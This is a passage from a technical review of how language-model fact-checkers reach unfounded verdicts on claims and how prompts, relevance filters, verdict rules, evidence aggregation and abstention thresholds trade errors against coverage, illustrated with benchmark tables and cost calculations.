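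### Are the models cautious, or do they check only the obvious part?

*When Verification Fails* (Liu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight commercial models on three existing benchmarks, asking them to accept or reject claims about clinical trial reports, scientific tables and charts. It used a closed-world rule, under which a checker should accept a claim only if the evidence supports every part of it. In 23 of the 24 comparisons between a model's two scores, the model was better at rejecting infeasible claims (those the evidence rules out) than at accepting feasible ones. If models were generally reluctant to withhold support, they should instead accept too many claims.

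This could be caution, or the models could be checking only the most prominent part of each claim. The researchers point out that the infeasible claims in these benchmarks usually have one obvious error, such as a changed number or a reversed trend, so checking only that part would catch most of them. To separate the two explanations, they wrote harder infeasible claims, in which the evidence supports the prominent part but contradicts a less obvious one. Finding the contradiction often requires combining several facts.

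| Model | Trial reports: feasible accepted | Ordinary infeasible rejected | Harder infeasible rejected | Charts: feasible accepted | Ordinary infeasible rejected | Harder infeasible rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 80.2% | 94.1% | 88.7% | 55.9% | 92.5% | 87.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.7% | 91.6% | 86.2% | 52.6% | 94.8% | 83.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 86.1% | 86.6% | 73.9% | 75.6% | 87.3% | 60.6% |
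| GPT-4o-mini | 71.3% | 85.1% | 73.4% | 66.7% | 59.2% | 50.7% |

All eight models rejected harder claims less often than ordinary infeasible ones on every benchmark. Liu and colleagues overstate this result when they conclude that the models check only the prominent part of a claim by default. A model that always did this would accept nearly all the harder claims, but GPT-5.4 rejected about nine in ten. The shortcut would account for the drops if a model used it on between 2% and 31% of the harder claims, depending on the model and the benchmark, and rejected the rest as often as ordinary infeasible ones.

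Difficulty explains at least part of the drop. Giving the models a list of the relevant facts didn't consistently improve performance on the harder claims, but adding an explanation of how the facts fit together did improve it. The models therefore seem to have trouble combining facts, which is a different problem from not using them at all.

There is also good evidence of caution. Stricter instructions made Gemini 3.0 Flash reject more of the harder claims but also accept fewer feasible ones, moving it close to Claude Sonnet 4.5's usual balance. Even telling it to list and check every part of the claim only made it stricter, with the same tradeoff. Some of the difference between these two models is therefore in how much support they require, not in how well they read.

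The evidence contradicted every infeasible claim, so none of these claims had a source that failed to address it. The study therefore can't show how often models rule when they should answer NEI. It is evidence against the idea that models generally lean toward approving claims. With only two options, "reject" is the safe answer both when the source contradicts the claim and when it doesn't address it. A model that was equally cautious in a three-way task might answer "refuted" when the source merely doesn't address the claim.

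### How much depends on what the prompt asks?

A prompt that calls only for a verdict does not require the model to state whether the passage is relevant to the claim. The model may not assess relevance at all, or it may detect a problem but not factor it into the verdict. Xu's experiments offer some support for the second possibility, but they involved conflicting evidence rather than off-topic passages.

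In a new conversation, Xu asked each model whether the evidence contained both support and refutation, and required a quotation for each. Xu excluded two models because they often failed to report both sides even where their own verdict had been "conflicting". Of the other two, GPT-5.6 Terra found both sides in 29 of the 44 conflicting claims that it had earlier marked "supported" or "refuted", and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 45. On claims that they had correctly marked "supported" or "refuted", they reported both sides only 8% and 12% of the time. When asked, these two models could usually identify conflicts that hadn't affected their verdicts.

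The direct question may have led the models to detect something they had missed the first time, as Xu acknowledges. It also reveals little about how they handle sources that don't address the claim. On NEI claims, the four models reported both sides only 6% to 14% of the time, which Xu interprets as a sign that they can distinguish missing evidence from mixed evidence. But a model that misclassified an uninformative passage as support would also report only one side. A better test would be to ask the models whether the evidence settles the claim at all.

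The models ruled on many more conflicting claims when Xu shortened the instructions. The original prompt explained in detail when to answer "conflicting", told the model not to reduce such cases to "refuted" and gave three worked examples. Xu's replacement gave only the four label names and a short definition of each. With it, the models ruled on 59% to 64% of the conflicting claims, up from 21% to 48%. They also gave slightly fewer false "conflicting" verdicts on one-sided evidence, so the detailed prompt had not simply made them use that label everywhere. Xu doesn't report the same comparison for NEI claims.

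Having the models list the evidence for and against each claim before giving a verdict helped less. Three of them gave fewer unfounded verdicts on conflicting claims, but Mistral Small 4 didn't improve. GPT-5.6 Terra's rate fell from 29% to 18%. The extra step removed 17 of its unfounded verdicts but added 11 false "conflicting" ones, for a net gain of six claims. The net gain was nine claims for Claude Sonnet 5 and 14 for gpt-oss-120b.

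Extra steps can make a checker less accurate. Dey and Collomosse had models split each claim into who, what, when, where, why and how, and look for evidence on each part separately. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on FEVER fell by 27.6 points. They attribute the drop to judging the parts without the rest of the claim. Checking the result against the full claim recovered about half of the accuracy the models lost across the tests.

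A system can also discard a doubt that one of its models expressed. Xu examined 27 unfounded verdicts that the earlier panel of three models had reached by majority vote on conflicting claims. In 13 of them, two models had outvoted a third that chose a neutral label.

### Which causes have the strongest evidence?

The best evidence comes from experiments that change a suspected cause and hold everything else fixed. By that standard, the order is:

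1. **NEI examples in training.** The researchers changed only these examples, and the effect appeared in three small models and one larger one. It applies mainly to checkers that someone has fine-tuned.
2. **The design of the prompt.** Different instructions produced very different verdicts from the same models on the same claims. The main gap is that Xu measured this for conflicting evidence, not for silent or off-topic sources.
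3. **Shared words.** The errors follow the expected pattern in science and law, but passages that share more words with a claim also tend to be harder to judge.
4. **The assumption that both texts describe the same events.** The evidence comes from comparing NLI datasets that also differ in other ways.
5. **The model's memory.** The experiments that removed evidence point to memory but don't fully rule out other explanations.
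6. **A general reluctance to choose neutral labels.** Models do underuse these labels, but that is the behavior to be explained. The proposed cause, a reward for guessing during training, remains untested in checkers.

Checking only the prominent part of a claim is left out of this order because every source in the experiment behind it either supported or contradicted the claim.

When a developer uses a current model through a prompt, the prompt's design becomes the first cause to consider. The developer can't inspect or change the model's original training examples, but Xu's results show that a few paragraphs of instructions can change a large share of the model's verdicts.

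## Does a separate relevance test reduce unfounded verdicts?

A relevance test is a separate step in which a model or program asks whether a passage bears on the claim, and discards it if not, before the checker gives any verdict. An invented example shows how much this could help. Suppose a checker returns a decided verdict on 14% of off-topic passages and the right verdict on 90% of passages that settle a claim. The test blocks 80% of the off-topic passages and wrongly blocks 5% of the good ones. If the test's errors are unrelated to the checker's, then

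false verdict rate = 14% × (1 − 0.80) = 2.8%

recall = 90% × (1 − 0.05) = 85.5%.

Over ten off-topic passages, the chance of at least one unfounded verdict falls from 78% to 25%.

Whether the relevance test is worth using depends on how often the retriever returns off-topic passages. If 800 of 1,000 passages are off-topic and 200 are good, the test prevents about 90 unfounded verdicts and loses 9 correct ones. If only 100 are off-topic and 900 are good, it prevents 11 unfounded verdicts and loses about 40 correct ones.

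A real test may also reject more good passages than this. GPT-5-mini, the best relevance grader in the study by Leung and colleagues, accepted 12% of irrelevant pages and rejected 14% of relevant ones. With those error rates, the false verdict rate would fall to 1.7% and recall to 77%. A test of relevance alone might reject fewer good pages.

A relevance test does little to reduce unfounded verdicts on passages that are on topic but contain no evidence for or against the claim. If the test lets 90% of these passages through and the checker rules on 30% of those, the rate of unfounded verdicts falls only from 30% to 27%.

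### When the test and the checker make the same mistakes

The 2.8% assumes that the test is just as good at blocking the passages that fool the checker as it is at blocking the rest. But a passage that names the right people and repeats the claim's wording could easily fool both. Out of 1,000 off-topic passages, 140 fool the checker and 200 get past the test. The result depends on how many passages are in both groups:

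| Passages that fool the checker and get past the test | Share of fooling passages blocked | False verdict rate |
|---|---|---|
| 28 (unrelated errors) | 80% | 2.8% |
| 56 | 60% | 5.6% |
| 84 | 40% | 8.4% |
| 140 (complete overlap) | 0% | 14% |

In every row, the test blocks 80% of off-topic passages overall, so that figure can't show whether the test helps. A developer should instead measure what share the test blocks of the off-topic passages that the checker has already ruled on.

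Overlapping errors can also reduce the loss of recall. If the checker would have misjudged every good passage that the test blocks even without the test, recall stays at 90%.

Earlier sections covered larger models and extra roles, filtered NLI training data, stricter page-level prompts and requiring two checkers to agree, with mixed results. The remedies below change the prompt, add a step after the verdict, change how passages are combined, or look for more evidence.

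### Telling the checker that silence isn't refutation

The simplest remedy is an instruction in the checker's prompt. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had language models write encyclopedia articles from memory, then used GPT-4.1-nano to check claims from the articles against Wikipedia or selected websites. Under their prompt, if the evidence doesn't mention something, the verdict on any claim about it must be "insufficient", never "refuted". In one of the prompt's three worked examples, the claim gives a school's founding year but the evidence gives only its location and courses, so the verdict is "insufficient".

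Saeed and Razniewski assert that without this rule a checker would treat a source's silence as contradiction and rule too many claims false, but they don't measure this effect. Their controlled comparisons vary how the models write the articles and keep the checker's way of judging them the same.

The concern is still reasonable. In a random sample of articles that GPT-5-mini wrote on subjects with a Wikipedia page, the checker marked 30.5% of claims "insufficient" and 1.2% "refuted". If it had wrongly refuted one in 25 of the "insufficient" claims, the reported share of false claims would have doubled.

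The checker also didn't always follow the rule. A program searched its explanations for phrases such as "does not mention" and changed 2.3% of the "refuted" verdicts to "insufficient". That catches only the cases where the explanation admits the silence. When a human expert reviewed a sample, agreement was lowest on "refuted" verdicts, at 82% of 33 with Wikipedia evidence and 70% of 10 with web evidence. (The published totals don't quite fit. Agreement on 82% means the expert called at least 27 of the Wikipedia claims refuted, but the stated total is 24.)

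The rule addresses only false refutations, and it could also prevent some correct ones, because it requires an explicit statement that contradicts the claim. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* gives an example of such strictness. A passage described *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* as a science-fiction film. The dataset's annotators judged that this refuted the claim that it is a horror film, but the checker did not.

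### Rules that check the verdict

The same study tested four rules that a program applies after the model has answered. Along with its verdict, the model reports whether each passage supports or refutes the claim, how confident it is, and how much of the claim the evidence covers. If the verdict breaks a rule, the program replaces it with NEI:

- A decided verdict needs at least one passage that the model marked as pointing the same way, with a confidence of 0.6 or more.
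- A "supported" verdict needs the model to report that the evidence covers what the claim asserts.
- If passages point in opposite directions, the verdict must be "conflicting", and a "conflicting" verdict needs passages on both sides.
- If the claim contains a reporting word such as "said" or "declared", a second model call checks whether the passages establish who said what and when.

The researchers ran Qwen 3.5 9B on 293 claims from FEVER, its adversarial successor FEVER 2.0, and AVeriTeC. The evidence came from small collections built from the annotators' evidence.

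| Rule | Verdicts replaced | Right verdicts lost | Wrong verdicts corrected to NEI | Wrong before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching passage | 9 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Coverage | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conflict | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Reported statements | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 24 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The rules removed 14 wrong verdicts and 10 right ones, and the number of correct answers fell from 220 to 215. The rule on reported statements caused most of the loss, partly because a list of words triggers it. For example, it reviewed the claim "35% of revenue goes to states. (In Nigeria)" because it matched the noun "states" as a verb.

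Replacing the nine verdicts in the last column doesn't change accuracy, but it may still be useful. In five of them, the model concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was refuted but gave "supported" as its verdict. The replacement label, NEI, was also wrong for these claims, but it is much less misleading than a false "supported". A better rule would have derived the verdict from the model's assessments of the passages, which would have produced the correct label in all five.

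When ten models judged identical evidence under the first three rules, the program replaced 114 verdicts. It changed 57 from right to wrong and 22 from wrong to right, and the other 35 were wrong both before and after. The net effect per model ranged from a gain of four correct answers to a loss of fifteen, depending on how reliably the model filled in the fields that the rules check.

In the small collections, the system also made more errors on Wikipedia claims labeled NEI when the evidence was on-topic than when it was off-topic. For 39 of these 65 claims, the collection had nothing on the subject, and the system got only one wrong. For the other 26, it held evidence for a closely related claim, and the system got 15 wrong.

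The rules caught few such errors. When the researchers switched to all of Wikipedia, 48 of the 65 NEI claims received a decided verdict that passed every rule. The published counts imply that the rules caught only five others, or about one in eleven of the unfounded verdicts. Shared errors would produce this result, because a model that misreads a passage as support also marks it as supporting, and the verdict passes. The researchers didn't check whether any of the 48 rested on good evidence that the annotators had missed, so the true number of unfounded verdicts may be lower.

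### Scoring the evidence as a set

Some claims can only be checked by combining several passages. In an example from the same study, the claim is that the founder of Acme was born in France. One passage says that Mira founded Acme, another that she was born in Alder, and a third that Alder is in France. If any one of these is missing, the other two look like support but aren't enough to settle the claim.

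A system that judges each passage separately has to combine the scores somehow. Taking the highest score can accept a claim when one passage looks supportive and another is missing, while averaging lets irrelevant passages drown out a decisive one. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *SURE-RAG*, who also ran the experiment on NEI training examples, propose a third way:

1. DeBERTa reads the claim with each passage and gives probabilities for support, refutation and neither.
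2. The system summarizes these across all the passages, recording for example the strongest support, the strongest refutation and how much the passages disagree.
3. A simple statistical model turns the summary into "supported", "refuted" or "insufficient".

The evaluation used 4,026 examples built from HotpotQA, a set of questions that usually need facts from more than one Wikipedia page. Some examples had all the necessary evidence. Others lacked a required fact, had only passages on a related topic, had irrelevant passages, or had an altered answer that the evidence refutes.

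| Method | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| DeBERTa, highest passage score | 0.595 |
| DeBERTa, average passage score | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o, prompted (438 examples) | 0.728 |
| SURE-RAG without retrieval scores | 0.837 |
| DeBERTa reading all passages together | 0.889 |
| SURE-RAG | 0.895 |

SURE-RAG did far better than the two simple ways of combining scores, but about the same as a DeBERTa model that reads all the passages at once. Its full score also depends on retrieval scores that came from how the researchers built the dataset. Without them, or with scores from an ordinary keyword search (0.835), it did worse than the DeBERTa model. Its main remaining advantage is that a developer can inspect the summary to see why it reached a verdict.

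The difficulty again depended on how much evidence was missing. Replacing complete evidence with irrelevant passages lowered the probability of "supported" by an average of 80 percentage points, while removing one or more required facts lowered it by only 42. If both averages cover the same questions, the system still gave "supported" an average probability of 38% to 58% when part of the evidence was missing.

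SURE-RAG also transferred poorly to HaluBench, a set of answers labeled for hallucination. Its F1 score for catching bad answers was 0.33, against 0.74 for GPT-4o. We can therefore infer little about how such a system would handle ordinary answers from good results on artificially removed evidence.

### Looking further before ruling

A checker can also respond to a "not enough information" verdict by reading more of the source. *DEEPSCIVERIFY* (Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues, 2026) does this for scientific citations. GPT-5.4 first compares the claim with the cited paper's abstract. If the verdict is "supports" or "contradicts", the system stops. If it is "not enough information", the system fetches the full paper, selects up to two passages that best match the claim, and gives them to GPT-4 along with the abstract for a final verdict.

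They chose a cautious model for the first stage because an NEI verdict isn't final there. On 565 claims with abstracts, GPT-5.4 answered NEI on 81% of the claims labeled NEI, compared with 74% for GPT-4, 61% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 56% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its caution also meant that it recognized only 62% of the supported claims.

On the 91 test claims, the two-stage system was right 86.7% of the time. The best model using only abstracts, GPT-4, scored 82.2%, so the difference is about four claims. The first stage decided 61 claims and got 57 right. The other 30 went to the second stage:

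| Result of the second stage | Claims |
|---|---|
| Right decided verdict | 13 |
| Correctly left as NEI | 9 |
| Wrongly left as NEI | 1 |
| Wrong verdict | 7 |

Sadeghi and colleagues describe the seven wrong verdicts as new errors, which implies that the first stage's NEI was correct. If so, the second stage ruled on 7 of the 16 claims (44%) that it should have left undecided. The system became more accurate overall but issued more unfounded verdicts.

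The dataset pairs each claim with an abstract, so the labels presumably describe what the abstract shows, and some of the seven "wrong" verdicts could be correct readings of the full paper. The abstract should also have been enough to judge the 13 claims that the second stage got right, so part of the gain may come from having a less cautious model reread it. Giving GPT-4 the same 30 claims with only the abstracts would separate the effect of changing the model from the effect of adding the full text.

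Reading further also takes time and isn't always possible. The system found the full text of 81% of 412 cited papers. A search usually took about two seconds, but one in twenty took nearly a minute or longer.

Searching for more sources has helped less. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* tests a procedure that asks the model whether its passages are sufficient and, if not, what fact is missing. The procedure then searches for that fact, up to twice. This resembles a separate sufficiency test, except that a "no" leads to another search instead of a verdict of "not enough information" (NEI). With the full collections, the procedure changed accuracy by −2 to +3 percentage points in the first run and by +1 to +4 in a better-controlled rerun. Across 293 claims in the rerun, it corrected seven verdicts and made one correct verdict wrong, which could still be chance (p = 0.07). It more than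 doubled the number of model calls.

An agent that chose its own searches was more cautious than a checker that searched once. On 714 further Wikipedia claims, the agent was right on 90 of the 238 labeled NEI (not enough information), compared with 67 for the single search. But it got fewer of the other claims right, and its overall accuracy was 1.5 points lower (−5.2 to +2.1). It also made nearly nine times as many calls.

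### How many claims should a checker decide?

Most of these remedies make a checker decide fewer claims, so comparing them means weighing the errors they prevent against the right verdicts they lose. Selective prediction makes this trade explicit. The checker gives each verdict a score and reports it only if the score reaches a threshold. Two numbers describe the result:

coverage = verdicts reported / all claims

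risk = wrong verdicts reported / verdicts reported.

Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the scores are reliable, also lowers risk. SURE-RAG's score is the probability of "supported" minus a penalty for uncertainty, such as disagreement between passages. An answer counts as wrong here if the evidence doesn't support it.

| Coverage | Risk, highest passage score | Risk, average passage score | Risk, SURE-RAG |
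|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 32% | 26% | 16% |
| 50% | 41% | 38% | 36% |
| 70% | 53% | 54% | 55% |

SURE-RAG loses its advantage when it accepts 70% of answers, but that is a poor test of its scores. The published risks suggest that the evidence supported only about a third of the answers. If so, any system that accepts 70% of them will be wrong on at least 53% of those it accepts, however well it ranks them.

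To choose a threshold, a developer has to decide how bad each outcome is. Let A be the cost of an abstention, for example the time a person needs to check the claim by hand, and F the cost of false support. If a "supported" verdict has probability p of being right, reporting it has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, so the checker should report it only if

(1 − p)F < A, or equivalently p > 1 − A/F.

The threshold for ruling "supported" is 80% if a false "supported" verdict is five times as bad as an abstention, and 95% if it is twenty times as bad. A false "refuted" verdict can be more or less harmful than a false "supported" one, so "refuted" needs its own threshold.

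The formula works only if the probabilities are accurate, meaning that about 80% of the verdicts given a probability of 80% are right. A safer method is to try several thresholds on labeled examples that resemble the real evidence, including plenty of NEI pairs, and choose the one with the lowest total cost. SURE-RAG's published risks give these costs per 100 claims, measured in abstentions:

| Coverage | Wrongly supported | Cost if F = A | Cost if F = 5A | Cost if F = 10A |
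|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 30% | 5 | 75 | 95 | 119 |
| 50% | 18 | 68 | 140 | 230 |
| 70% | 38 | 68 | 221 | 412 |

If a false support verdict is five times as bad as an abstention, 30% coverage is the best of these options, though only slightly better than abstaining on every claim and having people check them all. If it is ten times as bad, abstaining on every claim would be better than the other three options, and the developer would need a stricter threshold or a better checker.

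The same method works for a remedy that replaces W wrong verdicts and R right ones with NEI. The remedy saves W × F and adds (W + R) × A, so it is worth using when F/A is greater than (W + R)/W.

| Remedy | Wrong verdicts removed | Right verdicts lost | Worth using if a wrong verdict costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four rules, small collections | 14 | 10 | 1.7 abstentions |
| Four rules, full collections | 17 | 20 | 2.2 abstentions |
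| Three of the rules, ten models | 57 | 57 | 2.0 abstentions |
| Invented relevance test, 80% of passages off-topic | 90 | 9 | 1.1 abstentions |
| Invented relevance test, 10% of passages off-topic | 11 | 40 | 4.6 abstentions |

*The relevance-test rows assume that its errors are unrelated to the checker's. Some of the wrong verdicts that the rules removed were "conflicting", which may be less harmful than false support.*

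By this standard, the four rules are worth using for anyone who considers a wrong verdict at least two or three times as bad as an abstention, even though they lower accuracy. The second stage of DeepSciVerify has the opposite effect, adding 13 right verdicts and 7 wrong ones. If the dataset's labels are correct, it is worth using only for someone who considers a wrong verdict less than about 2.9 times as bad as an abstention.
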